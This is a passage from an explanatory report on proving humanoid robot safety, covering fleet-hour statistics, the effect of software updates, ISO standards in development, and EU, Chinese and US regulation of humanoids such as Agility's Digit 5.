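| 2 | 6.3 million | 630 |

Level e would take ten times as long, or more than eight years with no failures. Operating experience is therefore a realistic way to check a level d claim for a large fleet, but a maker can't use it to justify the first robots it sells.

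### Why fleet hours are a different measure

Even three million fleet hours without an incident wouldn't establish performance level d for Digit's person detection. The level applies to that one safety function, which is only tested when a person is nearby, but fleet hours include all the time the robots spend working. Agility's deployed robots work behind barriers, so their detectors could run for months without having to detect anyone at close range, and a faulty one could go unnoticed.

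The maker would learn more by counting encounters with people and the share that the detector missed. The robot can't do this alone, because its log won't include people it failed to detect. The maker needs a separate record, such as footage from cameras in the building, to compare with the log.

The absence of injuries doesn't prove that a safety function worked, either. If a detector misses someone who then walks away, nobody is hurt, but the function has failed. A robot also has several safety functions, and ten that each fail at the highest rate that level d allows would together produce a dangerous failure every 100,000 hours on average.

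Agility's total also combines hours from different robot models. Digit 5 has a new computer and new software for detecting people, so the older robots' hours provide some evidence about how well it walks and lifts, but almost none about how well it detects people.

### What a software update does to the record

The same problem recurs with every update. The 3/n formula assumes that the failure rate stays constant, and a software update can change it. If a maker with 500 robots updates the detector every month, each version collects about 300,000 hours. The lowest bound the maker can show for any version is therefore 10⁻⁵ per hour, ten times too high for level d, however many years the fleet has been running.

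Makers can preserve part of the record by keeping the safety functions separate from everything else. Updating the planner then doesn't change the safety controller's software, so the controller's past operating hours still count as evidence. However, a new planner may make the robot walk faster or carry heavier loads, which could require stops that the balancing software has never had to make. The maker should at least repeat its stopping tests with the new planner.

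Makers should rarely update the safety functions. This conflicts with how AI companies usually work, since a maker that learns that its detector missed a person will want to retrain it immediately. The maker should do so, but must then rebuild the evidence that the detector works by running the new version on every recorded encounter, including those the old version handled correctly.

### What the standards leave out

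Standards specify what evidence makers should collect. ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025) sets performance requirements for the safety functions of industrial robots and includes a method for measuring stopping times and distances. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public and where the people near the robot are working adults. It avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a complete application can be verified as safe for working with people. For example, a humanoid that is safe when it moves cardboard boxes may not be safe when it carries a knife.

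For robots outside industry, ISO points to other standards, such as ISO 13482 for service robots. A humanoid does not fit neatly into either category, since the same machine could work in a factory one week and a shop the next. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report by a study group at the engineering association IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025) find that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable without power. They identify stability as the area that most urgently needs performance measures and safety tests.

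| Standard | Covers | Leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Homes, public places, children | Published in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots, including those in homes | Industrial robots; dedicated rules for humanoids | Published |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in industrial workplaces | Homes, public places, robots steered only by an operator | Committee draft |
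| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | AI in safety functions, for machines in general | Requirements specific to humanoids | In development |

Carole Franklin of A3, the US automation trade association, told ZDNet Korea that ISO 25785-1, the draft standard for balancing robots, should appear around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. This part covers the robot itself, and a later part will cover installing the robot in a workplace.

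The draft would not have applied to the robot that kicked a girl in Xiangyang, because the museum was open to the public and because ISO excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. Most publicly reported injuries happened at shows, so the standard will do little to prevent the kinds of accidents that have occurred.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 deals with AI in safety functions. With conventional safety software, assessors can trace each requirement in the written specification to the code that implements it. They can't do this with a trained detector, because it has no specification of what a person looks like. According to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, the guidance covers three uses: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled machine, and AI tools that help engineers design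 safety functions.

Digit 5 uses AI to detect people as part of a safety function. An AI-controlled robot is much easier to certify today if the safety function doesn't rely on AI, as with a light curtain around the robot, because the maker doesn't have to show how well the AI performs.

An earlier technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), describes methods for all three uses. The new series adds a part that sets requirements. The third part is a set of worked examples, and the comment period for its draft closed in April 2026. Agility Robotics is contributing to the series and wants it to include the company's principles on measuring and monitoring safety models.

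### European law

Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. In the European Union, the main law for humanoids will be the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027. It sets health and safety requirements for the finished machine and lets the maker decide how to meet them.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) includes several requirements relevant to built-in constraints. A machine with some autonomy must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. The maker must protect safety software against tampering, and the machine must log the versions of that software installed after its sale. The requirement for a defined task is hard to meet for a humanoid advertised as able to do any chore. A maker could define the task as a list of permitted chores and places, but the robot would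 then need a guardrail to enforce the list.

EUbusiness reports that six categories of machinery will need certification by an outside body. Two of them concern safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour. A person detector that keeps learning in use would clearly fall into these categories. It is less clear from the wording whether they also cover a detector that stops learning before the robot leaves the factory.

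The EU's AI Act was due to add its own requirements for high-risk AI in machines, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* exempted machinery from direct application of the Act's high-risk rules. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses of AI and from 2 August 2028 to AI in many regulated products. For machinery, the European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body that deals with workplace risks, explains that a maker should then need one conformity assessment instead of two.

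Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) says the new requirements must reflect, among other things, risk management, technical documentation, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Monitoring and reporting would help most with humanoids, because they would create an official record of some near misses and injuries that currently have none.

For about 19 months, until August 2028, a maker will have to meet the Machinery Regulation but not the detailed AI requirements. Digit 5 should become generally available during that period. Its maker would still have to show that the robot is safe, but with less official guidance on how to test the AI.

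Where the AI Act applies directly, the same 2026 regulation lets a maker keep selling a model that was on the market before the deadline, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. After a significant change, the maker must meet all the requirements. This matches the statistical argument, since the old design's record no longer applies to a significantly changed design.

### China's registration system

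China has moved fastest to regulate humanoids specifically. People's Daily Online's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) describes a system launched in May that gives each robot a 29-digit code identifying its country, maker, model and serial number. Robots sold or used in China must be registered, and makers must recall products with a common defect. More than 28,000 robots had codes by then.

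According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, a service company that replaces a key part must get authorisation, link the code to the robot again and repeat the tests. The rule is useful because a new knee motor can change how a robot stops. Neither report mentions a similar test after a software update, which can affect stopping just as much.

A code identifies a robot but doesn't record what it did. An official quoted by Xinhua says that without reliable data it is hard to tell a user's mistake from a defect. This was the problem in Xiangyang, where registration would have identified the robot but the family also needed its command log.

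Binding technical requirements are still at an early stage. On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry, MIIT, published *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), a notice, open for comment until 9 December, that proposes nine mandatory national standards, including ones for electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethics. Each has a development period of 18 months, according to 72news.ru's Russian report *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026), so the standards could be ready in mid-2028, at about the same time as ISO 25785-1.

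The ethics standard would require some constraints that the international drafts don't emphasise. Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) lists a one-touch control that turns off a robot's emotional mode, explicit confirmation before intimate physical contact, and automatic privacy protection in private settings. An assessor could test the one-touch control in seconds, but the ban on encouraging emotional dependence would be much harder to test because dependence may develop over months of conversation.

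Under separate guidelines from the science ministry, developers should let people suspend, adjust or end a robot's operation when necessary, according to People's Daily Online's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). The guidelines don't solve the problem of stopping a biped without making it fall.

### US rules and bills

The United States tightly restricts foreign humanoids, based on where they were made and whether they could be used for spying. *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026), by the US law firm Mintz, explains that the communications regulator, the FCC, stopped authorising new foreign-made humanoids on 28 July 2026. Makers can apply for an exemption, but the review covers national security, supply chains and plans for US manufacturing. It doesn't cover whether a robot's stop button works, so a foreign robot with a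 reliable one can still fail, and American robots don't have to pass the review at all.

The restrictions could even weaken safety. Models that were already authorised can stay on sale, and a waiver lets them receive certain software updates until at least 1 January 2029. If the waiver then ends, makers might be unable to send out a software fix for a dangerous fault in robots already in use.

Most of the bills in Congress focus on foreign robots. The American Security Robotics Act would stop the federal government from buying or using humanoids from countries such as China, as Newsmax's *Lawmakers Push Bill to Ban Government Use of Chinese Robots* (2026) reports. The Humanoid ROBOT Act would extend a similar ban to federal contractors, according to the Office of Senator Bill Cassidy's *Cassidy Introduces Legislation to Protect Americans from Foreign Robots* (2025). The GUARD Act, described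 in Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026), would write restrictions on some foreign humanoids into law. None of the three seems to have become law by early December 2026.

One bill addresses safety more directly. AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Physical Systems Coordination Act of 2026* (2026) summarises a Senate proposal from July that would direct NIST to set up a working group on the combined risks of AI in physical systems. The bill had one co-sponsor and would not itself require any constraint.

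### Should makers wait for the standards?

Makers have good reasons to prefer industry-wide standards. Agility argues that a shared standard draws on far more experience than one company's internal rules. Franklin adds that if countries adopt the same standard, makers won't have to redesign their robots for each market. In *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, Novanta, a components supplier helping to write ISO 25785-1, favours rules that define a safe result and let the maker choose how to achieve it.

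Hasty rules could also be dangerous. A regulator that copied the emergency stop from robot arms might require humanoids to cut power immediately, which would make them fall. Agility needed several designs to make Digit stop safely, and a law written in 2023 might have required the wrong one.

Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, objects that humanoids will start working without fences within about 18 months, though the standards are nowhere near ready. He points out that a polished demonstration shows what a robot does in ideal conditions, not in rare and confusing ones. He also cites Erikk Cass of iMerit, who argues that a maker earns trust by showing how its robots learn from every failure. Cass estimates that humanoid makers' systems for doing this are about a decade behind those of self-driving car companies. His company supplies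 data for training AI, so it would benefit if makers agreed with him.

Prather and Keller say that humanoids need an accepted safety standard before anyone deploys them around the public or untrained people. They warn that without dedicated standards, the market will either stall or move ahead without adequate assurance.

The case for waiting is strongest for a company that keeps its robots behind barriers in the meantime, as Agility has done so far. But Agility plans to offer early access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027, about a year before ISO 25785-1 is due. The case is very weak for home robots, because the standard won't cover them.

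Makers could publish evidence before a standard is finished, including their detectors' miss rates, the slowest stop they have measured, the number of times supervisors stepped in, and the changes in each safety update. Companies would measure these differently at first, which would make comparisons difficult. Even so, a buyer could learn more from an imperfectly measured miss rate than from the total hours robots have worked behind a fence.
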